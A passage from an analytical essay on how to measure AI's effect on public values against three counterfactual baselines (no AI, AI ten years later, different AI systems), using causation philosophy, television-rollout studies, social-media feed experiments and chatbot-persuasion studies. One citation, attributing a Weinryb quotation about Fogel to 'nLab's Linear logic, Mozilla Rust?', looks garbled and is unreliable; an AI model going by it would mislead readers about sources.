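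Elster called this the scissors problem. A weak theory isn't enough to work out what the imagined world would be like, but a strong one implies that such a world could not have arisen. Without AI, search companies might have hired thousands of editors or found a cleverer way to index pages. A theory strong enough to settle which might also imply that somebody was bound to try training neural networks once chips were cheap and data plentiful.

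Some historical evidence supports that implication. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas attributed such coincidences to the state of the culture. Once the necessary parts of an invention exist, many people can combine them. In AI, several researchers worked out versions of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, between the 1970s and the mid-1980s, some without knowing of the others.

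The list doesn't prove that every invention is inevitable, because it leaves out anything that people could have invented but never did. Many of the inventors also read the same books and worked on problems that their contemporaries considered important. And a known idea can go unused for a very long time. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made clay animals that rolled on wheels, but their societies didn't build carts, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull them. Still, many separate groups were working towards AI, and its main ingredients were useful for other things, so stopping any one laboratory would more likely have delayed AI than prevented it.

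Fearon replies to Elster that an event can be inevitable and still have effects. The tide has to come in, but if it hadn't, the boat would still be lying on the sand. In the same way, railroads could have had effects even if they had to appear. In Fearon's view, an analyst needs a supposition that is "cotenable" with the other facts in the story, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman meaning that those facts could still have held if the supposed change had happened. Fearon illustrates this with a dispute about the First World War. Some scholars argued that without Europe's faith in attacking first, the crisis of 1914 would have stayed local. Scott Sagan replied that removing that faith would have changed other things about 1914 too, because states with purely defensive plans would have found it harder to protect their allies, which could have led to other wars.

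Another answer to Elster is that nobody has a theory of technical change as strong as step 4 requires. Historians can say that a shortage of railroads would have made canals more profitable, even though they can't say that railroads had to exist. This partial knowledge may be enough to judge some substitutes more likely than others.

Elster wanted to keep counterfactuals, but he told historians to look for a branching point, a moment from which history could really have led to the world they have in mind. nLab's *Linear logic, Mozilla Rust?* quotes a passage by Weinryb that applies this advice to Fogel. On this view, Fogel should have started in about 1830, when railroads came to the United States, and followed the country to 1890, which Weinryb admits would be "a huge task". A reply to Elster, *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), maintains that many economic historians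 differed little from him in principle.

These replies answer Elster's charge that the first baseline makes no sense, but cotenability remains a serious problem for it. Fearon expects the condition to hold more often for small causes, such as a single decision, than for large ones like nationalism, and the absence of AI is a very large one. In a world with cheap chips, huge stores of data and ambitious engineers, people would keep rediscovering machine learning. Removing the chips, the data or the ambition would prevent this, but each of those has also shaped public values in other ways. We could instead stipulate that every attempt fails for no particular reason. That would keep the rest of society intact, but it would require far more than the one small miracle that Lewis allowed.

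### What this baseline attributes to AI

Against this baseline, nearly every value change with AI anywhere in its history counts as AI-caused, even if the people whose values changed have never used or heard of a chatbot. Suppose that software for spotting stolen card numbers made online shopping safe, that shops in a small town then closed, and that its residents came to care less about the place. If the software was AI, then AI partly caused the change in their values. AI is also a cause when a translator loses work to a machine and starts to favour a basic income, or when investors grow rich on AI shares and turn against taxes on wealth. If researchers use AI to find a drug that adds ten healthy years to people's lives, and the public then changes its mind about when people ought to retire, that change counts too. The convictions people form in opposing AI also count.

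This breadth helps anyone who wants to know the total effect of AI on a society. But it makes the baseline much less useful for deciding what to do about any particular system, because the total combines the effects of a drug discovery with those of a manipulative companion app.

Some of the differences between that world and ours would also be accidental. After a divergence in 1956, different couples would meet and have different children, and by 2026 most of the public in the imagined world would be people who never existed in ours. They might have fought another war or elected other presidents. Fearon discusses a famous case of this kind, the Cleopatra's nose problem. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might have been less infatuated and history would have gone differently. The First World War might never have happened, but few people would list her nose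 among its causes. One test Fearon suggests is whether the supposed cause made the outcome more likely, and her nose made that war no more likely than countless other possible histories.

For public values, this means comparing the range of possible outcomes in each world. Suppose support for the death penalty would have ended up anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent without AI, and that every figure in that range was just as likely with AI as without it. A comparison with a single imagined history might show a gap of 20 points even though AI had no systematic effect on support. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence also compares probabilities, but it does not explain how to estimate them over seventy years.

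### Attitudes with no counterpart

Better estimates would not help with one group of attitudes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats said too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

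In a world where nobody has invented AI, the question of whether it is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace has no correct or even sincere answer. People there might have seen films about thinking machines and found them frightening, but they couldn't think that AI was developing too quickly, because it wouldn't be developing. We therefore can't set the first figure to zero and conclude that AI caused all 64 points of "too fast". By the same reasoning, AI would also have caused the 8 points of "too slow" and some 25 points of "about right", pushing opinion in all three directions at once.

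The baseline supports the claim that nobody would hold these attitudes if AI didn't exist, but it cannot show whether AI has made the public more cautious. To study that, a researcher would have to choose a broader value that people could hold in both worlds, such as a preference for slow technological change. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to give priority to protecting American workers in its approach to AI. People in a world without AI could also care about protecting workers, so a researcher could compare how much the two publics value it. About as many adults want the government to keep AI under human control, which has no obvious equivalent in a world without AI. The nearest might be wanting human control over automatic trains or missile defences, but someone could want that strongly and for quite different reasons.

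With a later divergence point, people can answer the question again, but they have different technology in mind. People in the 2022 world have feeds, face recognition and experimental self-driving cars, and many would call these AI. Suppose 40 per cent of them think AI is developing too fast. The 24-point gap between their answer and ours would come partly from changed opinions and partly from different ideas of what AI is, since many Americans in 2026 are thinking of chatbots that the other public has never used.

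## Second baseline: AI arrives ten years later

In the second baseline, people get the same AI systems we did, but ten years later. If "AI" means public chatbots, the divergence point falls shortly before November 2022, and the delayed society gets ChatGPT in November 2032. Meanwhile, it still changes in other ways, as its population ages, governments fall, and a generation leaves school without having used chatbots for homework.

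This world is easier to believe in than one where AI never appears, since so many groups were working towards AI. In the examples below, AI is late only because research went slowly.

### Same date or same stage

One can compare the two societies on the same date, or after each has had AI for the same number of years. In a hypothetical country, 80 per cent of parents in 2022 think pupils should write their essays without help. By 2032, after ten years of chatbots, 60 per cent think so. In the delayed version of the country, changes in schooling bring the figure down to 76 per cent by 2032. Chatbots then arrive, and the figure falls to 62 per cent by 2042.

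By 2032, AI's earlier arrival has made a difference of 16 points between the two versions. Ten years after chatbots arrived in each version, the gap is only 2 points (60 per cent in 2032 against 62 per cent in 2042). This second comparison shows that, for these parents, it hardly matters when a society gets AI.

The same-stage figure can mislead because the delayed country has had ten extra years of other changes. Support fell by 20 points in the actual country's first decade with chatbots and by 14 in the delayed country's. Support in the two countries ended up at similar levels mainly because it had already fallen by 4 points in the delayed country before chatbots arrived.

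A same-stage comparison helps with studying attitudes to AI itself. If pollsters in the delayed world asked in September 2036 whether AI was developing too fast, people would have much the same products in mind as Americans did when they were asked in September 2026. The same-stage comparison is also more useful to a government deciding whether to wait, but finding out how far AI is responsible for a country's values today requires the same-date comparison.

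### A formula for the head start

Let v(t) be the level of some value t years after AI arrives. If nothing else affects that value, and AI affects it in the same way whenever it comes, the delayed society goes through the same sequence ten years behind. On any given date, then,

effect of AI compared with a ten-year delay = v(t) − v(t − 10)

During the first ten years the delayed society has no AI, so its figure stays at the starting level, v(0).

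In a hypothetical country, 30 per cent of adults think it acceptable for household devices to record family conversations. Without AI, that share would have stayed at 30 per cent, but after AI assistants that work better when they can listen come on the market, it rises to 50, 60 and finally 62 per cent over three decades.

| Years since AI actually arrived | Actual support | Support if AI is delayed | Effect compared with delay | Effect compared with "never" |
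|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 30 points |
| 30 | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 32 points |

The two baselines are the same for the first ten years, since neither imagined society has AI during that time. After that they diverge quickly. By year 30, AI has raised support by 32 points compared with a world that never had it, but by only 2 points compared with a world that got it ten years late.

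Each figure in the delay column covers one decade of change, and together they add up to the last figure in the "never" column (20 + 10 + 2 = 32). The delay baseline therefore measures how much AI has moved a value in the most recent decade, while the "never" baseline measures how far AI has moved it in total. The effect measured against delay can be small even if AI caused a very large change in earlier decades.

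The choice of ten years is arbitrary, so anyone who relies on this baseline would do well to try several other delays. At year 30, a twenty-year delay gives an effect of 12 points, and a thirty-year delay gives the full 32, because AI would only just be arriving. If support rises steadily between years 10 and 20, a one-year delay gives an effect of only about one point during most of that decade. The calls in 2026 to pace AI development were for delays much shorter than ten years, so a figure calculated for ten years is a poor guide to how those shorter delays would affect public values.

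### When the gap does not close

The gap in the table shrinks because we assume that AI has the same effect whenever it arrives. A same-stage comparison then always gives v(t) − v(t), which is zero. But society may have changed enough by 2032 to respond differently to AI.

Suppose a scandal over secret recordings breaks out in 2027. In the actual country, many voters already like devices that listen, and parliament does nothing. In the delayed country, hardly anyone owns such a device, and parliament passes a law that keeps microphones off unless the owner turns them on each time. When AI assistants arrive five years later, their makers design them to work without listening. People get used to that, and support for recording rises from 30 per cent to only 40, then 44, then 45 per cent over the next three decades.

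This case needs two curves: v_E for a society that gets AI early and v_L for one that gets it late. The same-date gap then has two parts:

v_E(t) − v_L(t − 10) = [v_L(t) − v_L(t − 10)] + [v_E(t) − v_L(t)]

The first bracket is the head start, the change the late society will go through in its next ten years. The second is the same-stage gap, the difference that remains when we compare the two societies after the same number of years with AI.

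| Years since AI actually arrived | Actual support | Delayed support | Total gap | Head start | Different path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 4 points | 16 points |
| 30 | 62% | 44% | 18 points | 1 point | 17 points |

After thirty years the head start has almost disappeared, but the total gap is still 18 points, and it will settle at 17 if both curves level off. Delaying AI would have made no long-run difference in the earlier example, but here the timing decided whether the country ended up with a majority in favour of recording. A single survey at year 10 would not be enough to tell the two cases apart, because in both of them support is 50 per cent in the actual country and an estimated 30 per cent in the delayed one.

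### Does making a change come sooner count as causing it?

Someone might object that in the first of these examples AI has not changed anyone's values compared with delay, but has only made a change happen earlier. Whether hastening a change counts as causing it is an old problem about events of every kind. In *Event-causation*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1987) illustrates it with a forest fire.

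Heavy rain falls in April, and there are electrical storms in May and June. Lightning sets the forest alight in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. If a fire's date is essential to it, a May fire would have been a different fire, so the June fire would not have occurred without the April rain. On a simple counterfactual theory, where one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first, the rain therefore caused the fire. Bennett thought we should reject that conclusion, whatever theory implies it, because the rain only delayed the burning.

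Yet we call something a cause when it brings an event forward. Bennett imagines falling on a lamp at midnight and breaking it. Even if the lamp was bound to break within the year, the fall caused its destruction. Likewise, we say that events cause deaths, though everyone dies eventually. Bennett concluded that causing an event means making it happen "at a certain time rather than later or never". By that standard, AI causes a value change if it brings the change forward by ten years. We can state the claim exactly by naming an alternative to both the cause and the effect: AI's arrival in 2022 rather than 2032 caused half the public to accept recording devices by 2032 rather than by 2042.

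In "Causing, Delaying, and Hastening" (1992), Penelope Mackie traced the difference between hastening an event and delaying it to how each relates to preventing. The April rain delays the fire by preventing one in May, whereas lightning that hastens a fire does so by starting it. Mackie was inclined to think that something that delays an event is still a cause of it, even though we seldom call it that.

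There are exceptions in both directions. A snakebite victim who would have died within two hours gets an antidote and dies of a reaction to it ten hours later. The antidote both delayed the death and caused it. In the other direction, a lecturer plans a holiday in October, finds that she has to teach then, and goes in September instead. The teaching made the holiday come sooner but didn't cause it, since she went in spite of it.

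AI could hasten a value change in the way the timetable hastened the holiday. For example, a charity plans an October campaign to persuade a town to welcome refugees. It hears that AI-generated advertisements will fill every channel before an election that month, so it runs the campaign in September, and the townspeople change their minds a month early. AI affected the date, but the charity's arguments persuaded the townspeople. To judge whether AI helped bring about a change, it is therefore not always enough to know that the change came sooner with AI, and one also has to look at how AI made it come sooner.

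The measured effect includes delays as well as accelerations. If cautious chatbots delay public acceptance of a new medical treatment from 2030 until 2040, a survey in 2035 will find less acceptance than it would have without them, and that shortfall is an effect of AI. Yet few people would say in 2040 that AI had caused the acceptance. A researcher can report the shortfall without settling what "cause" means, but people who read "AI changed our minds" in a newspaper will take the claim in its everyday sense and expect more than a change in timing.

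### Contingency

Even if hastening a change counts as causing it, bringing a change forward by a decade seems less important than making one that would never otherwise have happened. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) offers a way to measure that difference. The framework is a tool for estimating how much good or harm an event does through some lasting feature of the world, such as the use of a particular keyboard layout. In its formulas, "value" means that good or harm, not what a public believes is important.

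T is how long the feature lasts, given the event. ΔT is how much of that time depends on the event, and ΔV is the good or harm that the event adds through the feature. They define

- significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value of the added time
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying the three gives ΔV. In the paper's example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value if it were present in four successive periods. Without the event, it is present only in the second and third periods, and the event adds the first and fourth. Persistence is then 4, contingency is 2/4 = 1/2, and significance is (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5. Their product is 9, the value the feature contributes in the two added periods.

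In the recording-device example, the feature is majority acceptance and the event is AI arriving on time instead of ten years late. In the first version of the story, at least half the public accepts the devices from year 10. If this majority lasts a hundred years, and would have begun ten years later but ended on the same date had AI been late, contingency is 10/100, or 0.1. In the version with the privacy law, support in the delayed country never gets above 45 per cent, so the whole hundred years depend on AI arriving on time and contingency is 1.

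A low contingency figure can mislead on its own, because a fixed delay makes up a smaller share of a change the longer that change lasts. If the majority in the first version had lasted a thousand years, contingency would have been only 0.01, but AI would still have added ten years of majority acceptance. If those ten years did serious harm, for example because the police used the recordings to find dissidents, that harm would matter even though the practice would have started later without AI.

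The measure also depends on the threshold chosen. At 50 per cent, the feature depends entirely on the privacy law, but if the feature were "at least 40 per cent acceptance", the delayed country would reach it too, and contingency would be far below 1. MacAskill and colleagues note that their definitions make most intuitive sense when an event mainly makes a feature last longer. They sketch an alternative in which contingency is ΔV / V, the share of the feature's total value that depends on the event. That would suit a case in which AI strengthened an existing attitude without changing how long it lasted, though someone would have to put a value on each degree of strength.

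### Places that had to wait for television

Nobody has observed a world in which AI arrives ten years later, but some places got an earlier technology later than others. In September 1948 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped licensing new television stations because neighbouring stations were interfering with one another, and it did not start again until April 1952. Cities that already had stations kept them, while many other cities had to wait.

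*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used such differences in timing to study voting. Large, rich cities tended to get television first, so simply comparing early and late places would have confused the effect of television with those of size and wealth. But a station's signal carried roughly a hundred miles, so it also reached rural places. Newton County, Indiana, with 27 people per square mile, was in Chicago's television market, while similar counties farther from a big city had to wait. Gentzkow compared changes in turnout across counties, controlling for lasting differences between them and for events that affected a whole region in a given year.

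Television lowered turnout in congressional elections by about 0.14 percentage points for each year that a county had it. The effect was about 0.2 points in years without a presidential contest, and smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero in presidential years. Gentzkow attributes the decline to people giving up newspapers and radio, which covered local politics better, for a medium that offered mostly entertainment. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were about 28 points less likely to have followed the campaign on the radio. The drop in turnout may therefore reflect what people knew more than how much they valued voting.

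These results allow a rough comparison of the two baselines. If turnout in non-presidential years falls by 0.196 points for every year of television, a county that gets its first station four years early will have turnout about 0.8 points lower (4 × 0.196) than if the station had arrived on the later date. That gap stays the same once both versions of the county have television. Gentzkow estimated that by 1970 turnout outside the South was 5.6 points lower than it would have been if the country had never had television, which is about half of the actual decline in non-presidential years since 1950. Other versions of the model gave estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points.

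After 1952, when late counties were also getting television stations, the turnout gap between early and late counties stopped widening but did not close. This would fit television continuing to lower turnout at the same steady rate everywhere. Gentzkow points out that it would also fit an effect that weakened over time but was smaller in the late counties to begin with. Depending on the model, the effect would take anywhere from 6 to 93 years to die out entirely. So even with thousands of counties and three decades of elections, the shape of v(t), which the delay baseline depends on, remains very uncertain.

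### Cable television in Indian villages

A 2009 study by Robert Jensen and Emily Oster is closer to the subject of values because it asked people about their attitudes. It surveyed 2,700 households in four Indian states and Delhi each year from 2001 to 2003. Of the 180 villages, 21 got cable television for the first time during the second or third year, so Jensen and Oster could compare changes there with changes in villages where access to cable had not changed. They found that within a year of cable's arrival, women became less accepting of husbands who beat their wives, less likely to prefer sons, and freer to make decisions for themselves.

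Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the analysis but found weaker support for several of its conclusions. Cable had no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8 per cent of the women in the sample. The result on wife-beating also depended heavily on one question, which asked whether a man may beat his wife if she misuses household money. Jensen and Oster had reported it as asking about a wife whose parents did not give expected gifts, such as jewellery. About 80 per cent of women in Tamil Nadu said yes, while 3.1 per cent did in a national survey that asked about such gifts. Without the household-money question, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant.

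Iversen and Palmer-Jones also warn that because so few villages changed status, some of the significant results could be false positives. The evidence that cable made women more independent held up better on the original measure, but was more mixed when Iversen and Palmer-Jones separated real freedom of choice from ordinary household duties. The study gives some reason to think a new medium can change attitudes quickly, but it is weak support for any particular number.

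### Why a local wait is not a worldwide delay

Television reached some places a few years later than others. Comparing these places does not show the full effect of delaying television everywhere, because the comparison leaves out effects they shared. If television led parties to choose more photogenic candidates, those candidates appeared on the ballot in counties with and without a station. Gentzkow removes changes that a whole region shares because many of them have nothing to do with television, but this also removes any that television caused everywhere at once. A worldwide delay would postpone those effects too.

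Influence also spreads from one place to another. Iversen and Palmer-Jones found in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, an earlier replication of the Indian study, that cable increased women's autonomy specifically in households without a television. Perhaps those women watched at a neighbour's house or talked to people who did. If attitudes can spread between households, they can also spread between villages, and a village still waiting for cable is then a poor stand-in for a world without it.

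A place that gets a technology later than others usually also gets a more finished product. A town whose first television station opened in 1953 could show programmes that the networks had spent years improving for other audiences. Similarly, a country that kept chatbots out until 2032 would get ten years of other people's improvements at once, and its values might catch up quickly or change abruptly. If nobody had chatbots until 2032, people would begin with something like the first ChatGPT, mistakes included, and would have no experienced users abroad to learn from.

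Finally, the waits were short. Three annual surveys can detect changes in adults' answers, but not the effects of children growing up with different expectations. With a ten-year delay, someone who was eight in 2022 would be eighteen when the first chatbot arrived, and would have formed most of their habits of study and friendship without one.

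## Third baseline: other AI systems were deployed

In the third baseline, people get AI when we did and use it as much as we do, but developers deployed different systems. Pupils still ask chatbots about their homework, and software still selects what people see on social media, but the chatbots give different answers and the feeds favour different posts.

A comparison with this world measures the effect of an AI system's design, not the effect of AI as such. The cause is one system and the contrasting alternative is another, as with the 15-point figure in the example of care for ageing parents.

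The measured effect depends on which alternative system the real one is compared with. Suppose nearly all adults in a country use the same chatbot, and 48 per cent of adults think rich people have a duty to give to charity. The figure would be 50 per cent if they had used a rival company's model, 47 per cent if they had kept an earlier version, and 42 per cent if the chatbot had always set out the arguments on both sides. The chatbot has therefore lowered support by 2 percentage points compared with the rival model, but raised it by 1 point compared with the earlier version and by 6 points compared with the version that presents both sides.

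### Amplified relative to what?

Researchers have examined this problem most closely for social media feeds. Critics often accuse a platform's algorithm of amplifying content such as conspiracy theories or one party's posts. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) reply that anyone making this claim has to answer the question "amplified relative to what?" The baseline could be a feed that shows the newest posts first, a random selection, or the platform's previous algorithm. They argue that no baseline is neutral for every purpose, because nobody can say how many people ought to see a given post, and they recommend comparing several algorithms.

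*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* uses as its baseline the share of all friends' posts that reach a user's screen. If a user's friends publish 1,000 posts and 200 of them appear, the baseline is 20 per cent. If the gardeners among those friends publish 100 posts, 20 would appear at the baseline rate. If 30 appear instead, the algorithm has amplified gardeners by 50 per cent.

The more usual baseline is a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Twitter (now X) had only this kind of feed until 2016. When it introduced a personalised one, it kept a random 1 per cent of its users on the old feed, including nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared how many people in this group and in a sample of users with the personalised feed saw posts by legislators in seven countries.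 In six of the seven, personalisation amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Germany, the exception, the difference was not significant. The gap was especially large in Canada, where personalisation extended the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent.

Those results describe Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in 2022. A more recent audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), found that X's algorithmic feed showed more political and right-leaning content than its chronological one. The algorithmic feed also showed left-leaning accounts 80 per cent more toxic content, with no significant increase for right-leaning accounts. Both studies measured what people saw, which is only a first step towards finding out whether it changed their values.

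### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

A chronological feed reflects the platform's influence, even though it looks neutral because it treats every account alike. It shows only the accounts a user follows, and the platform has influenced that choice for years through search results, suggestions of accounts to follow and earlier rankings. *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (Lum and Lazovich, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) uses a simulation to show how far this influence can distort a measurement.

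They imagine 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. At each step every account posts a number that represents its current interests, and the algorithm shows each user the posts closest to their own. It also gives a few favoured accounts an unfair advantage. For user i, it scores a post by account j as

|vᵢ − vⱼ| − b × Iⱼ

and puts the lowest scores first. Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the two numbers posted, Iⱼ is 1 for a favoured account and 0 for any other, and b is the size of the advantage. Users follow each account they are shown with a probability of 5 per cent. After 50 steps, Lum and Lazovich count how often the favoured accounts appear under the algorithm and divide by how often they would appear in a chronological feed.

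If the algorithm has had the same bias throughout, this ratio shows no amplification, however large the bias, because the favoured accounts have already gained so many extra followers that a chronological feed favours them just as much. If the algorithm had been fair for the first 50 steps and then heavily biased, it would show those accounts about four times as often as the chronological feed does. If the bias was strong in the past but is weak now, the favoured accounts can look disadvantaged.

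Huszár and colleagues' control group avoided part of this problem, because its members had never had the personalised feed. But they still saw posts that other people had found through the algorithm and passed on. The researchers therefore expected their comparison to understate the effect of personalisation.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed changes political opinions as well as what people see. The experiment ran in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. In all, 4,965 people completed the final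 survey.

About three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed. Some stayed on it and others switched it off, while some who had started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
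|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points, not significant |
| Considering the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point, not significant |
| Negative sentiment towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points, not significant |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points, not significant |

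Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt towards it than towards the other. The changes in opinion appeared mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. The main estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

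Gauthier and colleagues traced the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed conservative posts about 20 per cent more often, posts by political activists 27 per cent more often, and posts by news organisations 58 per cent less often. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds too. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it introduced and continues to see their posts.

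The asymmetry may also have arisen because the two groups of users differed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and they may have reacted differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not rule out unrecorded differences, such as a stronger desire for control. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the switching-off half of the experiment had more than three times as many participants as the other half and would probably have detected a reversal as large as the original effects.

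Removing a system now does not show what the world would be like if people had never used it, because they may keep the opinions it has already given them, as in the earlier case of feeds that disappear in 2025. The third baseline therefore has to specify when the alternative system replaces the actual one, as well as how the alternative is designed. To capture the actual system's full effect, the alternative has to replace it before people have used it.

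The switching-on half of the experiment comes closer to that, but its control group still used a platform that the algorithm had shaped. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. A user with a chronological feed would still see posts written to rank well. Some effects may also be visible only across a whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed consistently made the debate as a whole less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation among individuals.

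### Facebook, Instagram and Bluesky

An earlier experiment seemed to show that feed algorithms had little effect on political attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But after three months, the switch had not significantly changed their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

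This experiment only switched the algorithm off, so its result matches what Gauthier and colleagues found for the same change on X. It doesn't settle whether Meta's algorithms had altered anyone's opinions in earlier years. Critics have also disputed whether Meta's algorithmic feed was in its usual state during the study.

The fall in use is a problem for this baseline, which assumes that people use the alternative systems as much as the real ones. If a chronological feed makes people use a platform less, a researcher can either hold use fixed, to isolate the effect of the content, or let it fall, to see what would happen if a company made the change. Stray and colleagues define amplification with user behaviour held constant, because they want to separate the algorithm's contribution from that of users. That makes sense for studying what a ranking formula does to posts, but it would leave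 out too much in a study of values, since on X the algorithm changed people's opinions partly through the accounts they chose to follow.

Bluesky, a smaller platform, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could compare three designs. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment, which William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature*. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of the feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first favoured posts likely to attract clicks and replies, the second was chronological, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post a great deal.

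The first feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Its users came to see more hostility between the parties, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Their posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The third feed exposed people to less outrage and toxicity than the first and gave them a more accurate idea of what others considered appropriate. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the first feed did.

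Beliefs about what other people find acceptable differ from values, though people may adjust their values to match what they think is normal. Eight weeks is a short time for that to happen, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the experiment is better evidence of how feeds portray society than of how they change it.

### Chatbots with different slants

Researchers can give everyone the same task and vary only the chatbot. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. They discussed obscure political topics and, acting as a city's mayor, divided money among four services. People generally moved towards their chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own politics. Democrats with the conservative version, for example,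 cut education funding by an average of 5.7 per cent and raised funding for veterans by an average of 5.5 per cent.

The results for topics that liberals usually support show why the choice of alternative matters. People who used the liberal version ended up no more liberal on these topics than people who used the neutral one, but the neutral version had also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. Comparing the two versions would therefore suggest that the liberal chatbot had no effect, even though people who talked to it had changed their minds.

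Even an ordinary factual summary can slightly influence readers' political views. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues, in which 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), those who read GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 on related questions, and those who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47. Asking GPT-4o for a liberal slant moved readers of all political leanings to the left, while a conservative slant mainly affected people who were already conservative. The comparison with Wikipedia comes closer to measuring the effect of using AI at all than the comparisons among versions of GPT-4o, which measure the effect of design.

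A chatbot's manner, as well as its politics, can affect whether people change their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people each used a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always supported them. Among those whose chatbot always disagreed, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent for the balanced chatbot and 33 per cent for the supportive one. Each group had fewer than thirty people, so these figures are only a rough guide.

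Replacing one popular model with another may make less difference. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, none of which was told to persuade. Most participants discussed one of 12 policy topics, while a control group talked about travel. The policy conversations shifted people's views, but the researchers found no significant overall difference between the six models. The shift after talking to GPT-5 therefore counts as an effect of GPT-5 if the baseline is a conversation about travel, but little or none of it counts if the baseline is the same policy conversation with Grok 4.

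### What a rival model would have said

Models can give very different political answers, so the similarity in that experiment may seem surprising. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test in which researchers asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

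Ordinary requests seem to produce smaller differences. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues. Most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

One product can also give different people different answers. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterm elections from their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations on and then off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations in these preliminary results. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote gave outright advice. A baseline that replaces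 ChatGPT with a rival chatbot would therefore have to specify what information the rival retains about its users.

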